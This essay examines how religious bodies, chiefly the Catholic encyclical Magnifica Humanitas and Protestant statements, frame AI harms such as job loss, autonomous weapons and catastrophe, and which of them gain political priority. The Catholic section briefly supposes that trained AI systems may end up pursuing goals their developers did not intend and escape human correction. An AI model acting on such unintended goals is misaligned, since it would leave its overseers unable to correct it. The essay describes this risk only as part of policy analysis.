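# How religious institutions frame AI risk and which harms gain political priority

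## Religious authority, AI harms and political attention

Many religious institutions now take public positions on artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known statement is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV published on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter and among the most authoritative documents a pope issues. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Pope Leo XIII addressed the conditions of industrial workers.

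Leo XIV writes about work at length but does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), a review in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, faults him for this and for passing over catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to death or destruction on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Transformer notes that the Vatican's January 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, covers both subjects, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission.

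This complaint reflects a disagreement about which harms governments should address first. Most religious bodies start with human dignity (the equal worth of every person, whatever their ability or output), followed by work, children and war. Some AI researchers and policy advocates think extinction and loss of human control should come before all of these. Religious leaders' omission of these risks matters outside theology mainly if they can influence governments.

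### Who speaks for a tradition

A pope can commit the Catholic Church to a position because its *Code of Canon Law* gives him "supreme, full, immediate, and universal ordinary power". "Ordinary" means the power comes with the office, and "immediate" means he can use it in any diocese without going through the local bishop. Nobody can appeal against his decrees. The Vatican's central offices, the Roman Curia, act in his name and by his authority.

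Catholics owe the teaching in an encyclical less than the assent they give to defined dogma. Popes rarely make infallible definitions, and the two modern examples in Adibuah's *What is a papal encyclical?* (2026), from 1854 and 1950, both concern the Virgin Mary. Under the *Code of Canon Law*, Catholics owe "a religious submission of the intellect and will" to a pope's everyday teaching on faith or morals, even when he does not intend to settle the matter definitively.

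The restriction to faith and morals may not cover everything in a document about technology. Leo's teaching that a person's worth does not depend on what they produce is plainly moral doctrine. His suggestion that retraining can help people who lose their jobs to AI looks more like a practical judgment about labor markets, so it is not clear that a Catholic economist who doubts it is being disobedient.

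*Antiqua et Nova* came from two dicasteries, or Vatican departments, so it ranks lower than an encyclical. A commentary titled *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* treats the move from that text to an encyclical as a gain in authority as well as scope. The Vatican has discussed AGI, but in the document with less authority, which is a little awkward for anyone who wants the Church to talk about catastrophe.

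The Catholic Church also has an organization to distribute papal messages. Bishops are teachers in their own right under canon law, and their national conferences pass papal texts on. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) has a *Magnifica Humanitas* page with study resources and a statement by its president, Archbishop Paul Coakley. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales has a *Magnifica humanitas* page with a Vatican video and infographics. Papal teaching also still has moral weight across a worldwide network of Catholic schools, universities, hospitals and charities, according to Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish (2026), in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. This shows that the bishops passed the letter on, but it is very little evidence of how many Catholics read it or changed their minds.

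Most other traditions have no office with comparable power. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is a partial exception because a president and a body of apostles govern it. In the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, authority starts with the local congregation. Churches send representatives, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where they vote on resolutions. The Convention's *Resolutions* defines a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern, and distinguishes it from a motion, which calls for action. A resolution does not direct even the Convention's own agencies to do anything specific. The Convention also cannot give orders to a congregation. Its resolution on the autonomy of Baptist churches describes each church as free from coercion by any general Baptist body. *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention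 Meetings*, from the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions, adds that a resolution represents only the messengers who gathered at one place and time, and allocates no resources.

The World Council of Churches works on a larger scale but has no more power to command. Its *Resource Book* (2022) lists 352 member churches, representing more than half a billion Christians. (The Catholic Church is not a member.) Under its constitution and rules (2023), the council "shall not legislate for the churches", and its public statements have only the authority of "their own truth and wisdom". Several organs can issue these statements, including the assembly of delegates from all the member churches, which ordinarily meets only every eight years. Between meetings of the council's central committee, the general secretary can issue a statement alone, provided that it does not contradict established policy.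 So a report that the council "has called for" some rule on AI may refer to a statement approved by delegates from hundreds of churches or to one issued by a single official.

In Judaism, rabbis usually exercise this authority through the responsum, a written answer to a question of Jewish law. The Conservative movement, which stands between Orthodox and Reform Judaism, has a law committee with 25 voting rabbis. According to the Rabbinical Assembly, the movement's association of rabbis, six votes are enough to approve a responsum, so the committee can approve two answers that contradict each other. Even then, the individual rabbi remains the authority on how to apply the law, according to the notice at the head of Tucker (1993), *A Principled Defense of the Current Structure and Status of the CJLS*, a paper about that committee. Reform rabbis claim less authority for their responsa. My Jewish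 Learning's *Reform Judaism & Halakhah* describes a Reform responsum as an argument that has to persuade its audience. Orthodox Jews generally look to their own rabbi or to a scholar whose learning they trust.

A fatwa, which resembles a responsum in form, is a qualified Muslim jurist's answer to a question about Islamic law. Unlike a court's judgment, it ordinarily binds nobody, and a Sunni Muslim who finds it unconvincing can ask another jurist. Many Shia Muslims choose a senior scholar and treat his rulings as binding on themselves, but they do not all follow the same scholar. Buddhism has no common legal office either. When a monastic leader such as the Dalai Lama speaks about technology, people far outside his Tibetan tradition may listen, but he has no jurisdiction over a monastery in Thailand or Japan.

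A religious statement's authority over believers is separate from how well it represents their views. An encyclical is good evidence of what the Catholic Church teaches but poor evidence of what Catholics think, since the pope alone signs it. A Baptist resolution is much less binding, but people from local churches had to vote for it, so legislators may learn more from it about voters. Church law can't settle whether authority or representativeness counts for more in politics.

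### Four groups of harm

The AI harms that religious bodies and their critics discuss fall into four groups:

- Harms to work and income. AI takes people's jobs or lowers their wages, or the gains go to a small number of owners.
- Harms to persons and relationships. These include harm to children, artificial companions that displace human ones, the spread of falsehood, and biased decisions about people.
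- War and concentrated power. This covers weapons that choose targets by themselves, mass surveillance, and a few companies or states deciding the future of the technology for everyone else.
- Catastrophe and loss of control. Catastrophe means death or destruction on a very large scale, whether through misuse or accident. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

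Dignity is not on the list because it is a reason for objecting to a harm, and religious writers apply it in all four groups. At the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 webinar, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* (2026), the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot took a passage in which Leo criticizes the pressure to optimize and applied it to companies that use AI to screen embryos for traits such as height and IQ. A reader could easily have classed the passage under work, but Baggot applied it to a harm to persons.

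Counting how often a document mentions "control" would combine two distinct concerns, though they can overlap in practice. Leo warns that the growing ease of using AI weapons makes war "less subject to human control", in a passage that Shafiabady and colleagues quote. He is concerned about armed forces that choose to hand decisions to machines, so his warning belongs in the category of war. Loss of control in the stricter sense refers to systems that humans did not choose to release from their control and can't bring back under it.

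Some subjects belong in two groups. Nuclear war, for example, is both a question of war and one of the clearest ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. Kim Daniels of Georgetown University, who moderated the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, said the organizers convened the meeting in response to *Magnifica Humanitas*. So an encyclical that omits AGI led, within about two months, to a meeting on a catastrophic risk. This is only one case, and it produced a meeting rather than a law, but it is a reason to be careful about using the terms a document omits to predict what work it will prompt.

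### Frames and political priority

A frame is a way of describing a problem that specifies what counts as the harm, who is responsible and what should be done. A problem's political priority is how much time, money and legislation lawmakers devote to it compared with other problems.

If a bank replaced 2,000 call-center workers with an AI system, a bishop might describe this as an injury to the workers and their families, hold the bank responsible, and ask for severance pay and a say for employees. A researcher who worries about loss of control might see the same event as a sign of how quickly companies are handing tasks to systems that nobody fully understands. The researcher would focus on the system's developer and ask for outside tests before release. Both descriptions are true, but a parliamentary committee may have time for only one bill before the summer. If it takes up severance pay,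 harm to workers has higher political priority than loss of control that season, regardless of how the bishop or the researcher described the event.

A frame can be very common in public speech and still have low political priority, because lawmakers may praise a statement and then do nothing about it. The example also doesn't settle whether the bishop drew attention away from the researcher. That would be crowding out, a fall in attention to one harm caused by more attention to another. It happened only if the committee would have taken up the testing bill had the bishop kept quiet, and the committee might not have done so.

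### Routes from teaching to law

Shafiabady and colleagues observe that the Vatican cannot write safety standards or force companies to disclose how their systems work. The same is true of nearly every other religious body. Religious teaching can influence the law only through other people, and it does so in five main ways.

One way religious leaders can influence politicians is through their members' opinions. A trusted leader's statement can serve as an elite cue, a signal that people use to form an opinion on an issue, and politicians may then respond to what voters think. This process can fail if members don't hear the statement, disagree with it, or agree but vote on other issues.

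Lobbying needs fewer people, because churches and denominations employ staff who meet legislators, submit testimony and comment on draft laws, even on subjects most church members have never considered. The form of religious authority affects how much control leaders have over this work. A pope can tell a Vatican office what to work on, whereas a Southern Baptist resolution only communicates a concern to the Convention's policy staff.

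Allies such as a Christian Democratic party or a Catholic trade union can turn a religious principle into a manifesto or a wage demand, and eventually into a bill. But they have members and interests of their own, so by then the teaching has mixed with electoral calculation and workers' demands, and it is hard to tell how much of the final law comes from the religious teaching.

The Holy See is unusual among religious bodies in having a diplomatic service. The Vatican's code provides for papal envoys to states as well as to local churches, and for delegates or observers at international conferences. Their duties include negotiating agreements with governments. A pope can therefore raise an issue such as autonomous weapons with the foreign ministry of a country that has few Catholic voters. Other traditions mostly have to ask a friendly government to speak for them, or attend conferences as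 one non-governmental group among many.

Finally, religious leaders can talk to the companies directly. Vatican officials and technology leaders meet in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. Olah said that companies like his need moral guidance because they work under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Such talks may change how a company behaves, or what it asks of legislators, without first requiring a law. The influence of this route is also the hardest to verify from outside, since a company that adopts a safeguard after meeting religious leaders may have planned it anyway.

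## The Catholic position on dignity, work and concentrated power

In the first paragraph of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes that humanity can build either "a new Tower of Babel" or "the city in which God and humanity dwell together". The letter has five chapters and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). Much of what Leo writes about AI rests on two ideas that long predate computers, human dignity and the need to limit the power some people hold over others.

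Leo XIV had signaled the subject a year earlier, in May 2025, when he first met the cardinals after his election. He told them that he had taken his name mainly because of Leo XIII and *Rerum Novarum* (Leo XIV, 2025). He said the Church was now offering its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to AI, which posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour", as quoted by the Catholic news site Aleteia (2025).

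The emphasis on work predates Leo's papacy. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which Pope Francis approved, has a section on the economy and labor, and Leo quotes from that section in paragraph 150 of the encyclical. *Antiqua et Nova* is more of a philosophical treatise, and it often helps to explain the encyclical because the two texts share so much of their reasoning.

### Dignity and the word "intelligence"

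In paragraph 99, Leo explains why AI is not intelligence in the human sense, a distinction that bears directly on dignity.

*Antiqua et Nova* had set out the Vatican's reasoning in 2025. It describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean only that it produces the right outputs, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behavior from a human's. Anyone who treats the two meanings as the same will be tempted to apply the narrower one to people and value them for the tasks they can perform. Paragraph 34 rejects that standard because human dignity comes from being created in the image of God and stays intact in people who cannot exercise their abilities, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering.

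Someone who does not believe in God can't accept this argument as it stands. The Vatican seems aware of the problem and points to human rights as something believers and nonbelievers already agree on.

No test result could refute the claim that AI lacks human intelligence. According to a footnote in the same document, even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". The doctrine therefore implies nothing about what AI will be able to do. A Catholic could hold that a machine understands nothing and still expect it to replace most accountants. New technology could weaken some of the supporting remarks, however. The Vatican contrasts human learning with that of AI partly on the ground that AI has no physical body, which is a weaker point once the same kind of software controls a robot.

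Because the Vatican holds that only people are moral agents, it wants a human being to answer for every decision made with AI, and it says hospitals should never delegate treatment decisions to a machine. It objects to social scoring, in which an institution rates people on their past behavior, because an algorithm that defines people by their record leaves no room for them to change. It also calls passing off an AI system as a person for fraudulent purposes a grave wrong. The Vatican worries that children who grow up talking to chatbots may start to treat human relationships as transactions and see teachers as dispensers of information.

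Leo discusses transhumanism in paragraphs 115 to 117. The Vatican defines transhumanists as people who argue that technology will let humans overcome their biological limits and improve their physical and mental abilities. It objects that they treat the body as an obstacle, when in Catholic teaching a person is body and soul together and the body has its own dignity. In the same passage, it says the Church supports genuine scientific progress. Most Catholics would welcome an implant that restores a stroke patient's speech, but it is hard to say at what point repair becomes an attempt to escape the human condition.

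### Who holds power over AI

In the biblical story of Babel, people with a single language set out to build a tower that reaches heaven and to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Leo's fear, as ITIF's *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* sums it up, is that AI could become a modern form of the same pursuit of domination, uniformity and self-sufficiency. (ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that disagrees with much of the encyclical.)

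In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo sets Babel beside the story of Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court who went back to Jerusalem to rebuild its walls. The Book of Nehemiah lists who repaired each stretch: priests, goldsmiths, merchants, a man and his daughters, and many people working on the section in front of their own houses. The comparison has more to do with who takes part in the building and what they are building for than with whether to build. It is hard to read as a case against technology, because Nehemiah was a builder too.

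The Nehemiah story also illustrates subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong to the smallest community able to make them well. The Vatican applied this principle to AI in 2025, when it asked users, families, companies, governments and international organizations each to act at their proper level. It did not say which decisions belong to which level. This gap matters because a parish or town council could not restrain the largest AI companies, and a body strong enough to do so would itself hold a great deal of power.

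In paragraphs 92 to 96, Leo criticizes private power and what he and Francis call the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating every problem as one that technology alone can solve. The Vatican had earlier warned that people who think this way set dignity aside in the name of efficiency. Its medical example is using AI to decide who gets treatment based mainly on economic measures. If a hospital buys a system that ranks patients by expected benefit per dollar, someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, even though the ranking looks like a technical result. If one company sells the system to most hospitals in a country, its staff make that decision for millions of patients.

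The technocratic habit and the concentration of power therefore make each other worse. People who believe a question is purely technical have little reason to ask who decided it. The Vatican adds that AI poses a problem of its own because no single person can fully oversee the huge datasets these systems use. In the Vatican's view, this makes it easier for a company to manipulate a system for its own gain, or to steer public opinion for the benefit of an industry, without anyone being held accountable.

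In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI as "cultivated" and poorly understood. "Cultivated" suits the way developers make large AI models. They choose a design and data, and a training process then adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs improve, without anyone writing a rule for each answer. The developers can test the finished model, but they often can't tell from the settings why it gave a particular answer.

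This description makes the Vatican's earlier account somewhat harder to accept. Paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova* held that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", though it added that people may become less able to control them as the systems learn more independently. If developers cultivate AI somewhat as a gardener grows a plant, choosing its place and water but not the shape of every branch, they may not know exactly what goals a system has ended up with, and it becomes less safe to assume that it has the ones they intended.

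In paragraph 106, Leo calls for oversight and a slower pace. This makes sense because people who don't understand a system need time to find out what it does before they come to depend on it.

In paragraph 107, Leo goes further and argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. AI researchers use the word "alignment" for making a system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value, and many of them regard it as the field's central problem. If a company solved the technical problem completely, so that its system did exactly what the board of directors wanted, everyone else would depend on the judgment of the board and its successors. Even if the directors were decent people, they would be settling questions for the public that the public had never authorized them to settle.

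This argument is compatible with alignment research being indispensable, even if it is "not enough". A parliament would find a system that ignored its makers no easier to govern than one that obeyed them. The disagreement is more about which problem to address first. A researcher who expects very powerful systems soon may want to make them controllable first and argue later about whose values they follow. Leo's reasoning gives grounds to doubt that the argument over values can wait, since whoever controls the first such system will be well placed to prevent it.

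Leo speaks of "disarming" AI in paragraph 110. He probably does not have only weapons in mind, since the paragraph comes shortly after the one on who chooses the values and almost ninety paragraphs before the rules for war. Companies and governments racing to build the strongest system are also in a kind of arms race, and each has a reason to refuse the slower pace Leo wants unless the others accept it too.

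### Why a wage is not the whole of work

Leo's teaching on work is in paragraphs 148 to 164, where he has to resolve an apparent contradiction. If a person's worth doesn't depend on what they produce, it is not obvious why losing a job to a machine should be a moral problem, as long as the person has enough to live on.

Pope Leo holds that work is more than a source of income. The Vatican, quoting earlier papal teaching, had described it as a way for people to grow, build relationships, express themselves, exchange gifts with others, and share responsibility for the world and their society. On this view, losing a job cannot reduce a person's dignity, but it can deprive them of much that their dignity entitles them to. Hunger likewise does not lower a person's worth, and it is wrong to leave someone hungry because of that worth.

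This leads to Leo's claim that aid cannot replace work. A government check can cover an unemployed person's lost wage, but it can't give them colleagues, a skill that improves with practice, or the knowledge that somebody needed what they did that day. A family with no income still needs money right away, whatever the long-term value of employment, but on this view aid addresses only part of the harm of losing work.

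AI can also harm people who keep their jobs. The Vatican passage that Leo quotes in paragraph 150 concerns workers who have to adapt to the speed and demands of machines that could have been designed to support them. AI can take over the skilled part of a job, put the employee under automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. For example, an insurance office with forty claims handlers could use software to collect documents and draft letters while the handlers decide the claims. It could instead have the software decide and give the handler twelve seconds to press "approve". Employment would be the same in both cases, and wages might be too, but the Vatican would see an injury to the workers only in the second.

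Job losses also raise the question of concentrated power. If companies use AI to replace workers rather than complement them, the Vatican sees a substantial risk that a few people will benefit while many become poorer. It also warns that human labor might lose its economic value as AI grows more powerful, and that a world devoted to efficiency eventually treats people as a cost to cut.

Leo addresses demands to firms and states, particularly in paragraphs 156 and 164, and suggests retraining for people whose jobs disappear. The standard behind these demands is fairly clear from the earlier document. AI should assist human judgment without replacing it, and the international community should give high priority to job security and just wages. A firm could meet the part about judgment by choosing the first version of the insurance office, but this would be harder if its competitors chose the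 second and undercut its prices. That is one reason to address states as well as firms. A law that binds all the insurers in a country stops domestic competitors from undercutting the firm in this way, but it doesn't stop insurers abroad.

### Rules for AI in war

Leo sets out rules for AI in war in paragraphs 197 to 200. His warning about human control over AI weapons continues a argument the Vatican made in 2025, and that argument has two distinct parts.

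Part of the Vatican's objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make wars easier to start. Catholic teaching permits force only as a last resort in legitimate self-defense, and a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has less reason to exhaust the alternatives. Francis had already observed that remote-controlled weapons weaken people's sense of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it. The Vatican expected autonomous weapons to make this worse and to set off a destabilizing arms race.

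The Vatican also objects to letting machines decide to kill, because lethal autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. Pope Francis wanted a ban on their use, and the Vatican repeats his statement that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

A defender of these weapons might reply that an accurate machine would kill fewer bystanders than a frightened conscript, and that the bystanders would not care who made the decision. This reply has some force against the second part of the argument, and the Vatican can answer it only by insisting that a killing for which nobody exercised moral judgment is wrong in itself, even when fewer people die. But greater accuracy does not address the worry about how wars start. Governments might find precise weapons easier to justify and use them more often, and more wars could kill more people in total even if each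 one killed fewer.

### Counting the paragraphs

Critics often say that a religious text gives too much space to one harm and too little to another. Counting paragraphs is one way to check such a claim, and this is easy to do with *Antiqua et Nova* because the Vatican divided its longest section, "Specific Questions", under subject headings. The section has 59 paragraphs, numbered 49 to 107. The rule is to count every paragraph under a heading toward whichever of the four groups of harm the heading fits best, and to leave out headings that fit none.

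| Group of harm | Headings counted | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Work and income | Economy and labor (7) | 7 |
| Persons and relationships | Human relationships (8), healthcare (6), education (8), misinformation and abuse (5) | 27 |
| War and concentrated power | Privacy and surveillance (5), warfare (6) | 11 |
| Catastrophe and loss of control | None | 0 |
| Outside the four groups | Introduction (1), society in general (6), the environment (3), relationship with God (4) | 14 |

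Harms to persons take up nearly half the section, work about an eighth, and catastrophe nothing. The zero is misleading because paragraph 101, which is about the fear that AI could threaten the survival of humanity, is counted under warfare, where it appears. Sorting the paragraphs one by one would give catastrophe one paragraph. The group for war and concentrated power would stay at eleven, losing paragraph 101 but gaining paragraph 53, on the power of a few large companies. The 27 paragraphs counted under harms to persons also overstate those harms, because at least ten describe the purpose of medicine or education, or the good that AI could do, and mention no harm from AI.

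The passage on work in Leo's encyclical is 17 paragraphs long, more than twice the length of the one in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*. His rules for AI in war take up four paragraphs. His passage on the technocratic paradigm and private power takes up five, though he returns to power in paragraphs 107 and 110. The encyclical is much longer overall, with at least 200 numbered paragraphs against 117 in *Antiqua et Nova*, so its passage on work is not necessarily a larger share of the whole.

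A count like this is fair evidence of which topics the writers gave space to, but poor evidence of how serious they thought each harm was. Anyone can repeat it, and it would show a large change of emphasis between two documents if the counter used the same rule for both. But the Vatican gives eight paragraphs to education, most of which contain advice, and only one to its demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, which is among the strongest demands in the text. A count also can't show whether the space given to work reduced the space given to catastrophe, because the writers had no fixed length to fill and Leo could have added a page on AGI without cutting anything about wages.

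### Whether Leo understates the benefits

ITIF accepts that technology should serve human dignity but thinks Leo gives too much attention to the dangers of AI. Leo acknowledges that it can "heal, connect, educate and protect", but spends far more of the letter on job losses, social control, inequality and autonomous weapons. ITIF also thinks he exaggerates how unusual AI is, given that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet.

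ITIF's more interesting complaint is that Leo's approach neglects adoption. It argues that preventing harm does not by itself produce better healthcare or safer transport, and compares the approach to a food policy that focuses on contamination but neglects to feed hungry people. It wants governments to invest in infrastructure, help workers adapt and spread the technology widely. It mentions diagnostic tools for places with poor medical services and educational tools for people who had little schooling.

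Part of this criticism doesn't address the Vatican's claim, which is that products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. ITIF objects to Leo's statement that AI is not morally neutral, arguing that technologies have no moral agency and that a hammer can build a house or serve as a weapon. The Vatican also says that only human beings are moral agents, and that people can direct AI toward good or bad ends. But unlike a hammer, a system that ranks job applicants advises its owner on whom to hire, and its designers had to decide, knowingly or not, what makes a good applicant.

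ITIF also argues that the size of Western AI companies doesn't prove bad intentions, because they obey laws, compete with one another and respond to customers. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the companies are wicked, but Leo's argument in paragraph 107 also applies to well-meaning people who choose values on everyone else's behalf. Competition does weaken his argument somewhat, because customers who dislike one company's values can go to another, at least while several companies offer systems of similar quality. But it doesn't give that choice to people who are affected by a system without being its customers, such as an applicant whom the ranking system rejects.

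ITIF has a better case about the balance of the text. A pope need not give equal space to benefits that companies already advertise, but a slower pace would do harm, partly to the poor people whom the Church wants to protect. If a diagnostic tool reaches a district without doctors two years later, some patients will die in the meantime. Leo's defenders can answer that a government could slow the development of new systems while paying to spread existing ones. The Vatican wants wide access too, and fears that AI will otherwise lead to "medicine for the rich". The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, but they still dispute how much of the future benefit depends on systems that nobody has built yet. A supporter of Leo's position would also have to say how much delay he is willing to accept.

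### Whether retraining and wages have a future

Another objection is that Leo's remedies may fail as AI advances, even if he is right about the value of work. Retraining helps displaced workers only if there are other jobs to train for. When tractors replaced farmhands, factories and later offices had work that no machine could do. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work, and robots much of the rest, a retrained worker's new occupation may disappear too.

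The same problem applies to wages. Suppose an AI system can keep a small company's books for $300 a month, and a bookkeeper needs $3,000 a month to live. The owner has no commercial reason to hire the bookkeeper unless the bookkeeper offers something the system lacks. A law that requires a just wage doesn't help someone nobody wants to employ, and it could speed up the replacement by making human labor more expensive. Leo does not discuss AGI, so he does not address the case in which this happens across most of the economy at once. The Vatican did warn in 2025 that human labor might lose its economic value.

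One reply is that the extreme case has not arrived and may arrive slowly or unevenly, and that retraining is sensible for as long as AI eliminates some occupations and leaves others short of staff. This is correct, but it defends retraining only for a transition of unknown length.

Another reply is that Catholic teaching on work is a demand rather than a forecast. The Vatican says the goal of technological progress should not be to replace human work more and more, since that would harm humanity. Someone who accepts this will want to prevent a fully automated economy, and will not be much troubled that a policy of just wages would fit badly into it. The position is consistent, but a country that reserved work for people would give up cheaper goods and services, and its exporters would face competitors under no such restriction. Such a policy would probably need an international agreement,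 which brings back the problem of who has the power to enforce one.

The reply that best fits the tradition is that work includes more than employment. A woman who looks after her father, coaches a football team and repairs her neighbors' bicycles is working in the sense that matters to the Vatican, because she grows in skill, builds relationships and gives something to others. People could keep doing all this after the labor market collapsed, but they would need another income, presumably a payment from the state or from the owners of the machines. If that payment and unpaid work can together supply everything a job did, Leo's claim that aid cannot replace work becomes much weaker, because it would hold only for people who received money and had nothing worthwhile to do.

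The case for defending paid work still holds, but it rests more on Leo's concern about power than on his account of what work means. Employees can strike or change employers, and governments need their taxes. People who live on payments from the owners of the machines have no such leverage. Even if their days were full, they could lose their income through a policy change they had no means to resist. On this argument, the passages on work and on private power belong together, and a plan for an automated economy would have to give people both an income and a secure claim on the economy's wealth, for example through ownership.

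## Protestant, Orthodox and Latter-day Saint positions

Outside the Catholic Church, most official Christian texts on AI are short. An inventory in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) has fourteen main entries, many of them resolutions, guidelines and working groups. One entry is a position paper from Germany's Protestant churches that the compiler could not find. These texts usually start from human dignity, as Leo does. They differ from him, and from one another, mainly in the action they call for.

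### Southern Baptists

In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, published a statement of principles on AI for evangelicals, Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore, the ERLC's president at the time, said "no issues keep me awake at night" like those around technology and AI. Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* mentions data and privacy, sexuality, the relationship between AI and humanity, and public policy among the subjects of the statement's twelve articles. In each article the signers affirm some claims and deny others. On war, they affirm that AI might help to protect civilians, and deny that anyone can pass the moral blame for a killing to a machine. They ask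 for human oversight of lethal action, a milder demand than the Vatican's call for a ban.

Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention first voted on AI in June 2023. They overwhelmingly approved the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, according to Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). The resolution rests on the belief that God made human beings in his image. Like the Vatican in *Antiqua et Nova*, the messengers think society wrongly defines humanity by its capacities, which makes people seem less special each time a machine acquires one.

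The resolution's requests are much vaguer than its theology, and a senator could claim to follow them while voting for or against nearly any AI bill. The messengers asked civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI with "the utmost care and discernment", and asked everyone who uses it to be honest and love their neighbor.

They also wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Eschatology is the part of theology about the end of the world, and the hope here is that God will bring history to its proper end whatever people invent. The ERLC's *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity* repeats a similar claim from the 2019 statement, that nothing humans create can "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". Believing this doesn't require believing that AI will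 never do enormous damage, since Christians also trusted in God's plan during the Black Death.

Southern Baptists are far more specific about pornography. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Banning Pornography* (2025) asks Congress and the states to ban it outright, with age checks and civil liability, and asks officials to prepare for the effects of AI-generated material. It argues that God intends sexuality for marriage and that pornography degrades people who bear his image. It also cites the New Testament's teaching that God ordained civil government to restrain evil, which gives the convention a direct argument for a law.

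Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted eleven resolutions in June 2026, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). None of the eleven in the Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) names AI. The closest, on church attendance, accepts digital tools as aids to ministry but holds that a church is a physical gathering where baptism and the Lord's Supper must take place.

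The leaders of the Convention's agencies and seminaries did publish a text on AI that month, the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), from Lifeway, the Convention's publishing house. It is mainly about how pastors may use chatbots. The leaders say pastors should tell colleagues and the congregation about any use of AI, check whatever it produces, and keep members' personal details out of it. Pastors should not pass off its writing as a sermon or let it replace counseling. The leaders reason that ministry depends on trust between people, and that a machine can't be a disciple or make one. This is probably the most usable of the Southern Baptist texts for a congregation, though it has no recommendations for lawmakers.

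### The National Association of Evangelicals

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) is an umbrella body for American denominations, churches and charities. The NAE's page on AI policy starts from Genesis 1:26–27, where God creates humans in his image, and moves quickly to protecting vulnerable people. It describes efforts to defend states' right to regulate AI, act against AI-generated explicit material, and seek limits on chatbots that encourage self-harm or addiction.

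Its president, Walter Kim, has also signed a much broader text, the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which Christian and Jewish leaders issued in October 2025 at a Rome summit sponsored by the American Security Foundation. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes it at length. The signers asked for AI that is accurate, transparent, private and secure, and that respects human dignity and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children. Their theological reasons include the image of God, the duty to care for the world, and the ban on idols, which they applied by refusing "to idolize or worship AI".

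The same statement includes a "red line" on superintelligence, which the signers define as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. They said nobody should develop it until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". By signing, the head of the main American evangelical association endorsed a condition on loss of control that Leo's encyclical lacks.

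It is unclear how far this commits American evangelicals. Kim signed as one of a group, and superintelligence is not among the three efforts listed on the NAE's policy page, although the page recommends the association's podcast with Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, published in July, Kim (2026) presented the statement's five principles as a moral framework for AI and argued that "we must shape AI before it shapes us".

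### Ecumenical and mainline churches

The World Council of Churches' main worry about AI in 2023 was the lack of rules. Its central committee, which governs it between assemblies, accepted that narrow uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) were already proving useful. But it shared the concern, Orthodox Times reported, that nobody was effectively regulating a technology that could do enormous damage as well as great good. The Council's *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* recommends that churches press their governments for swift regulation and that their theological colleges study what AI means for how humans understand themselves.

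Three years later the committee's moderator, the German Lutheran bishop Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, still thought the rules lagged behind the technology. The World Council of Churches' *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026) gives his theological reason for wanting rules, which is that people answer to God for what they do with AI. He called this responsibility an indispensable part of their relationship with God. The council has also worked on AI in warfare, and in June 2026 it joined some 200 organizations in opposing AI in military "kill chains", according to Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*.

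The Church of England's first concern was work. In February 2024, its General Synod, the elected body that makes church law, passed a motion that the church announced as an affirmation that work is key to human dignity and purpose in the face of an AI revolution. The church has also committed to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Vatican launched in 2020, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum.

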